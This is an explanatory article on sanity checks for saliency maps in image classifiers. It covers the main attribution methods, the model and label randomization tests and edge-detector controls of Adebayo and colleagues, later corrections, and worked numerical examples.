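# Sanity checks for saliency maps: untrained networks and edge filters as controls

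## Saliency maps, edge filters and untrained networks

A saliency map is an array of scores, one for each element of a neural network's input, intended to show how much each element mattered to the network's output. For an image classifier, the elements are pixels, and the scores usually appear as a heatmap the size of the image. A saliency method produces such a map from a network and an input.

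Sanity checks test a saliency method by comparing its map with a control that cannot contain anything the network learned. One control is the map that the same method produces for an untrained copy of the network. Another is the output of an edge filter, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues named these tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) and reported that some widely used methods fail them.

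### Why nobody can check a map directly

Researchers need indirect tests of saliency maps because nobody knows the correct map for a real network. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) note in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already knew which pixels mattered to a model would have no reason to estimate their importance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a map has an unknown score for every pixel, but those scores only have to account for one prediction, so infinitely many maps fit.

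For years people judged saliency maps by eye. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) had no ground truth, so they looked through maps for a random sample of 200 images and checked whether the highlights fell on the object or on the background. They also checked whether, in a picture with both a monkey and a spoon, the map for "monkey" concentrated on the monkey. But many maps look speckled, and they conceded that nobody could tell in advance whether the speckle was an artifact or an accurate picture of a network that relies on scattered pixels. If the network does rely on scattered pixels, a cleaner map would be less accurate. Maps should be judged on faithfulness, the degree to which their scores match what the model's output depends on, and a pleasant appearance is poor evidence of that.

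Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, also found problems with empirical measurements of saliency maps. If scrambling the highest-scoring pixels makes the class score collapse, the map may have found the right pixels, or the scrambled image may simply be unlike anything in the training data. Another common measurement is the share of the map that falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object, but a network can legitimately use context. Their own map for a cabbage butterfly also highlighted the leaf. No empirical test they could think of separated a bad method from a badly behaved model, so they turned to axioms, properties that any reasonable method ought to have. Sanity checks are meant to catch methods whose maps cannot be about the trained model, not to recover the correct map.

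### How the main methods compute a map

Each layer of a neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes them through a simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\max(z, 0)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, called the logit, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities. Saliency methods mostly work on the logit, since the probability of one class can also rise just because the scores of the other classes fall. In the formulas below, $x$ is the input and $S(x)$ is the logit of the class of interest.

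The simplest map is the gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied to image classifiers:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

The gradient gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the logit changes when that pixel changes slightly. The idea comes from a linear model, $S(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of each weight in $w$ measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the gradient gives the weights of that function. One backward pass, the same computation used in training, produces the whole map. For colour images, the map keeps the largest absolute value among the three colour channels at each pixel.

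Because the gradient is local, it can miss inputs that matter. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one input and one ReLU, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. But the function is flat beyond $x = 1$, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero and the network's only input is assigned no importance.

Gradient times input multiplies the two arrays element by element:

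$$E(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product of gradient and input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The resulting maps look much crisper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that the crispness may come from the photograph, because a black-and-white edge in the picture can create an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. The product is also zero at every pixel whose value is zero. If black is stored as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly finds the ball. The product does not fix the one-input example either, since it equals $2 \times 0 = 0$ there.

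Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues derived from their axioms, does repair it. The method needs a baseline input $\bar{x}$, a reference that stands for the absence of any signal (for images usually an all-black picture), and it averages the gradient along the straight line from there to the real input:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = \Big(\int_0^1 E_{\text{grad}}(x_\alpha)\, d\alpha\Big) \odot (x - \bar{x})$$

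Here $x_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)\,\bar{x} + \alpha x$ is the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the input a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. The scores always add up to this change, $S(x) - S(\bar{x})$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points replaces the integral.

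The factor $(x - \bar{x})$ brings back the problem of the black ball, because any pixel that equals the baseline input scores zero, whatever the network does with it. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) shows that Integrated Gradients with a black baseline input fails to highlight black pixels on a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The paper proposes Expected Gradients as a remedy, which draws many baseline inputs from the dataset so that no single colour is automatically treated as unimportant.

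SmoothGrad tackles the speckle. Smilkov and colleagues showed that the gradient at a pixel can swing sharply between images that no human could tell apart, so they averaged the maps of $N$ noisy copies of the image:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{E(x + g_1) + E(x + g_2) + \dots + E(x + g_N)}{N}$$

Each $g_i$ is a fresh array of Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $E$ can be any of the maps above. Judged by eye, the maps were best when the noise level was 10 to 20 per cent of the image's range of values, and using more than 50 copies changed little. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the average of signed gradients is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the network. Implementations that average absolute values lose this property. VarGrad uses the same noisy copies but takes the variance of the maps at each pixel, $\text{Var}_i\,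 E(x + g_i)$, and so highlights pixels where the gradient is unstable. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each map before averaging.

Guided Backpropagation alters the backward pass itself. An ordinary gradient passes a ReLU only where the ReLU's input was positive on the way forward. An older method, DeconvNet, ignores the forward pass at this point and lets a signal through only where the signal itself is positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two conditions. Take three ReLUs whose forward inputs were 2, −1 and 3, and suppose the signals −4, 5 and 6 arrive at them from the layer above:

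| Method | What gets through | Signal passed down |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | units with positive forward input | −4, 0, 6 |
| DeconvNet | positive signals | 0, 5, 6 |
| Guided Backpropagation | positive signals at units with positive forward input | 0, 0, 6 |

The maps are sharp, but they are no longer gradients of anything the network computes, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged. Wang and colleagues also object that the method cannot identify negative influences on the output. Early on, *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) reported that Guided Backpropagation produced nearly the same map for either animal in a photograph of a cat and a dog.

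Their own method, GradCAM, works at the last convolutional layer. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel or filter, across an image and records at each position the weighted sum of the values underneath. The array it produces is a feature map, and a convolutional layer has many. GradCAM weights each feature map $A^k$ by its average gradient over the $Z$ positions, then adds them up:

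$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{GradCAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The final ReLU keeps only regions that raise the class score, since negative ones probably belong to other objects in the picture. The resulting map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for VGG and AlexNet, and GradCAM enlarges it to the size of the image. Guided GradCAM multiplies this enlarged map pixel by pixel with the Guided Backpropagation map, so all the fine detail in the product comes from Guided Backpropagation.

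Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output as a quantity to share out. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the network's output as the total "relevance" and pass it down layer by layer, keeping the total constant. In the basic rule, each neuron $k$ hands its relevance $R_k$ to the neurons feeding it in proportion to what they contributed:

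$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}} R_k$$

where $a_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight of its connection to $k$. A neuron with relevance 6 that received contributions of 2 and 1 thus passes down 4 and 2. LRP is really a family, because many rules keep the total constant; the ε-rule, for instance, adds a small number to the denominator so that it never reaches zero. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that the basic rule collapses into gradient times input when all activation functions are piecewise linear, as ReLU is, provided that the denominator includes each neuron's bias (the constant it adds to its weighted sum). LRP, DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation all send something other than the true gradient back through the network, and the literature groups them as modified backpropagation.

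### Edge filters and other controls without a model

The Sobel filter is a convolution whose weights a programmer fixed in advance. It uses two 3×3 kernels, one for changes from left to right and one for changes from top to bottom:

$$K_x = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -2 & 0 & 2 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_y = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A patch with three identical rows (0, 0, 1) is dark on the left and bright on the right. Multiplying it by $K_x$ entry by entry and summing gives $1 + 2 + 1 = 4$. With $K_y$, the top row contributes −1 and the bottom row +1, so the vertical response is 0. The edge strength is $\sqrt{4^2 + 0^2} = 4$. On a uniform patch, both responses are 0 because the entries of each kernel sum to zero. The Laplace filter uses second derivatives, in a single kernel that responds to edges of any direction. The Canny detector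 smooths the image, thins the edges to lines one pixel wide, and then drops weak edges that do not connect to a strong one.

An edge detector involves no classifier, yet Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for the same photographs and found some of the pairs strikingly similar. Edge images also tend to highlight the parts of an object that look relevant to its class, which invites confirmation bias. A viewer recognises a bird's outline, for example, and assumes the network used it. The resemblance alone is weak evidence against a saliency method, because networks may well rely on outlines, in which case a faithful map would also look like an edge image.

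An edge filter provides a model-free control, which is a map made without using the model. Hooker and colleagues used the Sobel filter and random scores, reasoning that any method worth using should outperform both. The Sobel filter is usually the more informative control because its output depends on the picture. A saliency method that only traced the picture could beat random scores but would have no obvious advantage over Sobel.

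Some authors call such controls "model-agnostic", which is confusing because the term has an older and quite different use. Sarpong and Commey apply it to methods that work on any model as a black box, using only its outputs. LIME, the best-known example, hides various parts of the input, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear formula whose coefficients become the scores. LIME's map can therefore change when the model changes. An edge filter never queries the model, so its output doesn't depend on the model.

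### Why an untrained network is more than noise

An untrained network has random weights, but whether its saliency maps are also random depends on its architecture. In a linear model, the gradient is the weight vector, so random weights give an image of white noise. A convolutional network's maps have more structure because, even before training, the architecture restricts each kernel to a small neighbourhood and applies the same kernel across the whole image.

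Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that networks with random weights produce features useful for classification. They also cite *Deep Image Prior*, in which Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky fitted a randomly initialised network to a single damaged picture and could remove noise or fill in missing parts. The network was trained on no other images, so any prior information it had about natural images came from its architecture.

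The same authors of the sanity checks also work through a small case that explains why random convolutions yield edges. Their network has one random 3×3 kernel $w$, followed by ReLUs and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel $(i,j)$ is then

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{(p,q) \in B_{ij}} w_{p-i,\,q-j}\; a_{pq}$$

where $B_{ij}$ is the 3×3 block of positions centred on the pixel, and $a_{pq}$ is 1 if the ReLU at position $(p,q)$ is active and 0 if it is not. So the gradient depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are on. Across an even patch of sky they are all in the same state and every pixel gets the same score. At an edge the pattern differs from its surroundings, and the edge stands out in the map, although the kernel is random and nobody trained anything. Whether the argument carries over to many stacked layers they left as a conjecture.

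The untrained network is a demanding control because it keeps the picture and the architecture and removes only what training put into the weights. A map that stays the same after this removal may still carry some information about the architecture, as Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge, but it cannot help someone find a fault in what the network learned.

### Scores for how alike two maps are

Comparing maps by eye would bring back the original problem, so the tests need a similarity score. Adebayo and colleagues used four.

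Two of them are Spearman rank correlations. Each map's pixels are put in order of score, and the correlation between the two rankings runs from −1 (reversed order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). With $n$ pixels, no ties, and $d_i$ the difference between the two ranks of pixel $i$,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The rank correlation between two saliency maps can depend heavily on whether one ranks the signed scores or their absolute values. If every sign flips in a map with scores (4, 3, −2, −1), the signed correlation between the original and the new map is −1, while the correlation of absolute values is 1. If the signs flip at random across a large map, the absolute correlation stays at 1 and the signed correlation falls to about 0. Which one is relevant depends on whether the user cares about the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against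 it.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of two images $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{SSIM}(a, b) = \frac{(2\mu_a \mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean within the window, $\sigma^2$ is the variance, and $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. The score is the average over all windows, and it equals 1 for identical images. Adebayo and colleagues used windows five pixels wide. Later experiments cast doubt on SSIM for noisy maps.

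The fourth score compares histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), where "gradient" means a change of brightness within the map, not the network's gradient. HOG divides each map into cells, here 16 by 16 pixels, and measures how strongly the lines in each cell run in each direction. The score is the Pearson correlation between the two maps' measurements. Two maps with the same contours in the same places therefore score high even if their individual pixels differ.

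To find out what a low score looks like, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps for 50 ImageNet pictures with random noise. On average, all four scores were within 0.002 of zero. But two maps of the same photograph can score well above a map and unrelated noise merely because both follow the photograph's outlines.

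## The randomization experiments of 2018

The randomization experiments began in a short workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones and measured how much the saliency maps changed. They tested Inception v3, a deep convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and two small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each network, they computed the Spearman correlation between the maps from the trained and random weights, averaged over 200 test images.

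The Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps seemed not to change at all, however much of the network was randomized. For the gradient and Integrated Gradients, the correlation fell at first but then held up surprisingly well as randomization moved through the middle of Inception v3. The sweeping conclusion was that random and trained networks give similar maps, both visually and numerically.

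The workshop paper also has a conjecture about the cause. Split the network into a lower part $g$ with weights $\gamma$ and an upper part $f$ with weights $\theta$, so that the output is $f(g(x;\gamma);\theta)$. Adebayo and colleagues proposed that a saliency map depends mostly on the lower part,

$$E(x) \propto h(g(x;\gamma))$$

where $h$ stands for whatever the saliency method does. If this is right, randomizing the upper layers cannot change the map, because $\theta$ does not appear in the formula. Randomizing the lower layers could change it, but perhaps not by much, since random lower layers may pick out nearly the same simple features as trained ones. As evidence they cited Alain and Bengio, who got a test error of only 2 per cent on MNIST using features from an untrained convolutional network.

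Later that year, Adebayo and colleagues superseded the workshop paper with a NeurIPS paper, which they presented as a conference spotlight. They added a second test, based on shuffled labels, along with more data and three more similarity scores, partly to answer objections from Sundararajan and Taly. They also reached a narrower conclusion. The gradient, one of the suspiciously stable methods in the workshop paper, passes the tests in the NeurIPS paper.

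### What an invariance rules out

Every saliency method has invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that leave its maps as they were. Write $E_M(x)$ for the map that a method produces from model $M$ and input $x$, and let $T$ be some change to the model, such as replacing all its weights. The method is invariant under $T$ if

$$E_{T(M)}(x) = E_M(x)$$

for every input $x$. Now suppose that someone wants to use the maps for a task that requires telling $M$ and $T(M)$ apart. Debugging is such a task, because a network that has learned a bad rule and one that has learned a good rule differ only in their weights. If the maps are the same for both, nobody can do the task with them, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the method can safely be rejected for that task.

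Maps differ in how sensitive they are to a model's weights. The two extremes are the gradient of a linear model, which changes whenever the weights do, and the output of an edge filter, which uses only the input image.

Failing the randomization test can count against a saliency method, but passing it does not show that the method explains anything. Random noise drawn anew for each map would pass, because the map would change completely whenever the weights changed. In slides for a later talk on the work, Adebayo and colleagues concede that the checks show only whether a method is invariant, not whether it is good. One of the NeurIPS reviewers had made the same point and added that designing new methods to pass the checks would not advance the field much.

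The argument also requires identical maps, while the maps compared in the experiments are only more or less similar. Adebayo and colleagues set no similarity threshold above which a method fails, so they judged methods by considering the maps and several scores together. The missing threshold matters a great deal for methods whose maps change moderately under randomization, though little for a method whose maps barely change.

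### Replacing the weights layer by layer

In the model randomization test, Adebayo and colleagues compute a trained network's saliency map for an image, give the output layer new random weights, and compute the map again. Then they randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights are left. After each stage, they compare the new map with the original. They call this top-down procedure cascading randomization.

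In Inception v3 the cascade has 17 stages. The first is the layer that produces the logits, the next eleven are "mixed" blocks that each contain kernels of several sizes, and the last five are ordinary convolutional layers close to the input. In every block Adebayo and colleagues replaced all the trainable parameters, including the biases and the variables that rescale each layer's output. They drew the new values from a normal distribution with its tails cut off, and got the same results with a uniform distribution.

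The first stage randomizes the logit layer, which already makes the network useless as a classifier. The logit for "junco" no longer has a learned connection to juncos, even though all the layers below can still respond to feathers and beaks. A map that is supposed to explain the junco logit should therefore change at this stage. The later stages show how much of the map comes from the lower layers.

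Cascading randomization cannot isolate the effect of one layer, because by the tenth stage ten blocks are random. So Adebayo and colleagues also randomized a single layer while leaving all the others trained.

They repeated both versions on two kinds of small network. A convolutional network with two convolutional layers reached a test accuracy of 99.2 per cent on MNIST, and a fully connected network reached 98.7 per cent. They also trained both kinds on Fashion MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes instead of digits.

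Adebayo and colleagues rescaled the scores to lie between −1 and 1 before comparing maps. This discards completeness for Integrated Gradients, but they accepted the loss, arguing that viewers can't see the sum of the scores in a heatmap.

Like gradient maps, maps from Integrated Gradients and from gradient times input scored within 0.005 of zero on all four similarity scores when compared with Gaussian noise. Pairs of unrelated noise masks scored nearly as close to zero, except that pairs of uniform noise masks averaged 0.078 on the HOG score.

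### Which maps changed

The gradient changed, and so did GradCAM. These are the two methods that Adebayo and colleagues list as passing.

However, GradCAM's pass depends on which similarity score is used. In the SSIM plot for Inception v3, GradCAM is at the top with Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, which both fail, so by this measure its maps were among the least changed. This is probably because GradCAM's maps are smooth and often zero over large areas, and two windows of zeros count as a perfect match under SSIM.

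Adebayo and colleagues reported that the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not change on any network or dataset, no matter how many layers they randomized. When they randomized a single layer and left the others trained, the maps stayed almost the same whichever layer they chose.

Adebayo and colleagues trained an Inception v4 network to predict children's ages in months from hand X-rays, using several thousand images from a contest run by the Radiological Society of North America. They made a Guided Backpropagation map for one X-ray, replaced every weight in the network with random values, and made the map again. They describe the two maps as virtually indistinguishable. A radiologist shown the second map could easily have thought the highlighted bones explained the age estimate, although the randomized network had learned nothing. Because this is a single image with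 no similarity score, it shows that such a mistake is possible but not how common it would be.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on the measure. Their maps hardly changed visually, and in the junco example the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks were random. The rank correlation of absolute values, SSIM and the HOG score also indicated little change. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, and on Inception v3 the signed curves for both methods coincided with the plain gradient's. By that measure, the two methods are as sensitive to the weights as the gradient, which passes the test.

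Multiplication by the input explains the split. To demonstrate this, Adebayo and colleagues dispensed with the network altogether. They took ImageNet pictures $x$, drew two unrelated random vectors $u$ and $v$ to stand in for gradients, and compared $x \odot u$ with $x \odot v$. The picture dominated both products. A case with four pixels shows how this happens:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
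|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness $x$ | 9 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| First random "gradient" $u$ | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Second random "gradient" $v$ | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| $x \odot u$ | 5.4 | −4.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| $x \odot v$ | 3.6 | 5.6 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

The two bright pixels have the largest absolute scores in both maps because they are bright, and the rank correlation of the absolute values is 0.8. The signed correlation is −0.2, since the signs come entirely from the random numbers. A heatmap that shows only magnitudes would look much the same for both maps and would resemble the picture.

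Adebayo and colleagues conclude that methods that multiply by the input "could conceivably mostly return the input" when the gradient is noisy. One reviewer of the paper accepted this effect but objected more to the special role that the multiplication gives to zero. That role is reasonable for MNIST, where zero means that there is no pen stroke, but arbitrary for photographs, where black is just another colour. The reviewer saw the outline that survives randomization as a side effect, and the treatment of zero as reason enough to avoid these methods.

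Whether Integrated Gradients fails depends on how a user reads the map. A user who looks only at which regions are highlighted would be misled, because the map for a random network highlights similar regions. But the signs of the values do change, so a user who distinguishes evidence for the class from evidence against it would notice the difference. Researchers later disputed whether to use absolute or signed values.

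### The erratum on Guided Backpropagation

Adebayo and colleagues later withdrew part of their best-known result. An earlier version of their paper had said that Guided Backpropagation is completely invariant to the weights. In an erratum on the front page of their code repository, they write that it is insensitive to the higher layers, but that its maps become distorted when the randomization reaches the lower ones. They add that the map from a completely random network still looks very much like the input image, and that the paper's findings are unchanged overall.

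The original claim was that the map after randomization matches the map before it, while the erratum's claim is that it resembles the photograph. Both can be true, but a map can easily change and still resemble the photograph, as the maps from Integrated Gradients do. Once the lower layers affect the map, the strict argument from invariance no longer covers the whole network, and Guided Backpropagation could in principle reveal a difference between two networks whose lower layers had learned different things.

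The strict argument still covers the upper layers, which matters for a classifier because the logits for "cat" and "dog" share every weight except those in the last layer. A method that is insensitive to the last layer therefore cannot show why the network chose one class over the other. This is consistent with the nearly identical maps for the cat and the dog that Selvaraju and colleagues had already reported.

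An independent rerun supports the corrected version. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) repeated the top-down procedure with 200 ImageNet images and found that Guided Backpropagation maps stay identical when the network's last layer is random. They describe the 2018 finding as insensitivity to the later layers, which the erratum leaves intact, and draw the same conclusion from it, that a method ignoring the last layer cannot explain the prediction faithfully. The corrected result also closely resembles the workshop paper's conjecture that the map depends on $\gamma$ and not on $\theta$.

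The old claim that Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM show "no change regardless of model degradation" is still in the conference proceedings and in the November 2020 version of the preprint, although according to the erratum the preprint has been updated. The repository is the better source to cite for this result, and it also has a notebook that reproduces the corrected behaviour. The correction should also apply to the single-layer experiments, for which the paper reports almost unchanged maps whichever layer is random. Adebayo and colleagues did not revisit the radiograph in the erratum. Since that example involves a completely random network, it is best treated as one picture from one network and not as evidence of full invariance.

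The result for Guided GradCAM is even less reliable. GradCAM is one of the two factors in its map, so the map must be zero wherever GradCAM is zero. Adebayo and colleagues report that GradCAM changes under randomization. If its zeros move, the zeros of the product must move too, and it is hard to see how the product could show no change. A reviewer of the submitted version noticed that the Guided GradCAM maps looked pixel for pixel like the Guided Backpropagation maps beside them, and that in one example a corner that GradCAM had set to zero was not zero in the product. The reviewer suspected an implementation error. The published paper defines both methods correctly but keeps the claim of no change. Guided GradCAM may well inherit some of the weakness of Guided Backpropagation, but complete invariance would contradict its formula.

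### Training on shuffled labels

The label randomization test compares two trained networks, which avoids the objection that nobody would deploy a random one. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 7 might carry the label 2, and trained a network until it predicted the shuffled labels for more than 95 per cent of the training images. It could only do this by memorizing each image's label, because there was no pattern to learn. On new images the network did no better than guessing, which for ten classes means about 10 per cent accuracy. The researchers then made saliency maps for the same test images from this network and from one with the same architecture trained on the true labels.

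The same reasoning applies to labels. If a method's maps do not depend on the labels used in training, they cannot explain anything about how images relate to labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a model trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its maps were the same as those of a properly trained model, they evidently had nothing to do with the connection between a scan and its diagnosis.

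When the network was trained on shuffled labels, the gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. GradCAM's maps also changed, breaking up into disconnected patches. With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, mainly the signs changed. The shape of the digit remained clearly visible, so an analyst might mistake a map from the network with shuffled labels for a legitimate one. The effect was strongest on MNIST, where the background is zero, so multiplying by the input gives zero everywhere outside the digit.

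Guided Backpropagation's maps visibly changed in this test. Adebayo and colleagues criticize them for still looking plausible. For the network trained on shuffled labels, the map gave positive scores to most of the digit. This is a fair warning to anyone who judges maps by eye, but it is a weaker finding than if the maps had not changed. The abstract's description of some methods as "independent both of the model and of the data generating process" is stronger than this experiment supports.

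One reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues doubted the logic of the test, because the features that help a network memorize an image might also help it classify the image. A network trained on random labels and one trained on the true labels could then rely on the same pixels for different purposes, and two faithful maps would look alike. This is quite likely on MNIST, where nearly all the information in a digit is in its strokes, so a network has to rely on them whether it memorizes digits or recognizes them. Different maps therefore show that the method responds to what the network learned, but similar maps could mean either that the method doesn't respond to it or that both networks rely on the same pixels.

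The reviewer still expected some difference between the maps, and raised the paper's rating to 8 after the authors added more methods and some ImageNet results. But the reviewer still wanted a thorough discussion of the label test and more ImageNet experiments. In the published paper, the label test covers only MNIST and Fashion MNIST.

### The comparison with an edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues open the paper with three rows of images, one each for photographs of a junco, a corn cob and a wheaten terrier. Each row shows the maps that seven saliency methods produced for Inception v3, followed by the output of an edge detector. Guided Backpropagation and its variants, whose maps had changed least in the randomization tests, also produced the maps most similar to the edge detector's output, as measured by SSIM.

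A saliency map that looks like an edge image and stays the same when the network's upper layers are randomized may mostly be a processed copy of the photograph. The resemblance alone proves little, and the lack of change alone does not show what the map contains. Adebayo and colleagues think it reasonable to regard some saliency methods as, in effect, image processing similar to edge detection or noise removal. Their calculation for a single random convolution supports this view.

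In a further experiment, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by the output of an edge detector, which set everything except the edges to zero. The saliency maps for this edge-only image looked much like those for the full photograph. They conclude that saliency methods mostly use the edges of the image. But the experiment changes the network's input as well as the method's, and a network that relies on edges would respond similarly to both images, so faithful maps would also be similar. Blaming the method would require at least a case where the network's prediction changed on the edge-only image but the map did not.

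All three reviewers of Adebayo and colleagues raised some form of this objection. One wrote that the likeness is not surprising, since neural networks do process edges and shapes, and asked for a simple correlation between edges and saliency scores. This reviewer rated the submission marginally below acceptance, partly because it lacked measurements that would have been easy to make. Another thought the maps only somewhat resembled an edge detector's output and that the differences might reflect real differences between models. Even a perfect match could come from a model that does something more complicated than detect edges. The third applied the point to the calculation with one convolution. Such a network is little more than an edge detector followed by a sum, so a map full of edges may be the correct explanation of it.

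The objection that a trained network may rely on edges weakens the visual comparison with an edge detector more than it weakens the randomization tests. Even if the network relies on edges, there is no reason for the same edges to keep the same scores in the map after the layers that turn edges into a class have been randomized. Resemblance to an edge detector therefore counts against Guided Backpropagation only in combination with its insensitivity to the upper layers. For methods like the gradient, whose maps change when those layers do, edges in the map are not evidence of a fault.

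## Proofs about which maps can reflect the model

Randomization experiments show that some saliency maps barely change when random weights replace a network's learned ones, but they don't explain why. Researchers can work out the map by hand for very simple networks. For some saliency methods, they have also proved what the map must look like in larger networks under certain assumptions.

### Linear models

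In the linear model $S(x) = w \cdot x$, the gradient is $w$ for every input. SmoothGrad also gives $w$, since it averages identical gradients. Both methods therefore pass the model randomization test.

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the path from the baseline input $\bar{x}$. Here the gradient is the same at every point of the path, so

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 w \, d\alpha = (x - \bar{x}) \odot w$$

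Adebayo and colleagues print $w/2$ instead of $w$ in this formula because they included an extra $\alpha$ in the integral. The factor of ½ violates completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the change in output. For example, with $w = (2, -1)$, the input $(3, 4)$ and a baseline input of zeros, the output changes from 0 to 2. The correct scores, 6 and −4, add up to 2, but the halved scores, 3 and −2, add up to only 1. The error doesn't affect their argument that random weights give a noisy copy of the input, because halving every score doesn't change the picture or the ranking.

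A map can be right about a linear model and still mislead people about the data. Suppose one input contains a signal plus noise, and a second input contains only the same noise. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second input from the first, so $w = (1, -1)$. The second input has no statistical relation to the signal, but its weight has the same magnitude as the first one's. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such inputs suppressor variables and lists the gradient, LRP, Integrated Gradients and LIME among the methods that assign importance to them. The score is faithful because the model's output depends on the second input. But a doctor who used the map to judge which parts of a scan are related to a disease would draw the wrong conclusion, and no randomization test would reveal the error.

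### Why one random filter marks edges

The 2018 calculation for a single random convolution is easier to follow in one dimension, here with the filter $(-1, 0.5, 1)$. At each position, a unit multiplies the left neighbor by −1, the value at that position by 0.5 and the right neighbor by 1, then adds the products and applies a ReLU. The network's output is the sum of the results over all positions. The input is a step from bright to dark, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, with the 1s continuing to the left and the 0s to the right.

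| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit active | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Adebayo and colleagues count a unit at exactly zero as active, so the dark stretch has active units. Each input value feeds the unit on its left with weight 1, its own unit with weight 0.5 and the unit on its right with weight −1. The input's gradient is the sum of these weights over the active units. In a flat stretch all three units are active, which gives $1 + 0.5 - 1 = 0.5$ whether the stretch is bright or dark. At position 3 the unit on the right is off, so the −1 drops out and the gradient is 1.5. Across the step, the gradient is 1.5, 1, −1 and −0.5, so the edge stands out from a uniform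 background.

The gradient is correct here. Raising the third value by 0.1 raises the output by 0.15, as the map indicates. The filter is random, but the network responds differently near the step.

With a single filter, an edge appears in the map only if it switches some ReLU on or off. If we reverse the step, so that the signal goes from dark to bright, the weighted sums at the step become 1 and 1.5. Every unit is then active, the gradient is 0.5 everywhere, and the map shows no edge. So Adebayo and colleagues slightly overstate the single-filter case when they write that the formula makes clear why edges will be visible.

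Different filters can also mark the same edge with different scores. If every weight in the filter changes sign, the boundary stays in place, but the gradient for the original signal becomes 0 on the bright side, except at its last two positions, where it is 1 and 0.5, and −0.5 on the dark side. Two maps can therefore have the same contours but scores that lead to different conclusions.

Guided Backpropagation and the gradient are the same for this small network, so it can't explain why they behave so differently in the randomization experiments. The output is the sum of the ReLUs, so every backpropagated signal is positive and Guided Backpropagation discards nothing. The two methods differ only when the weights above the ReLUs have mixed signs.

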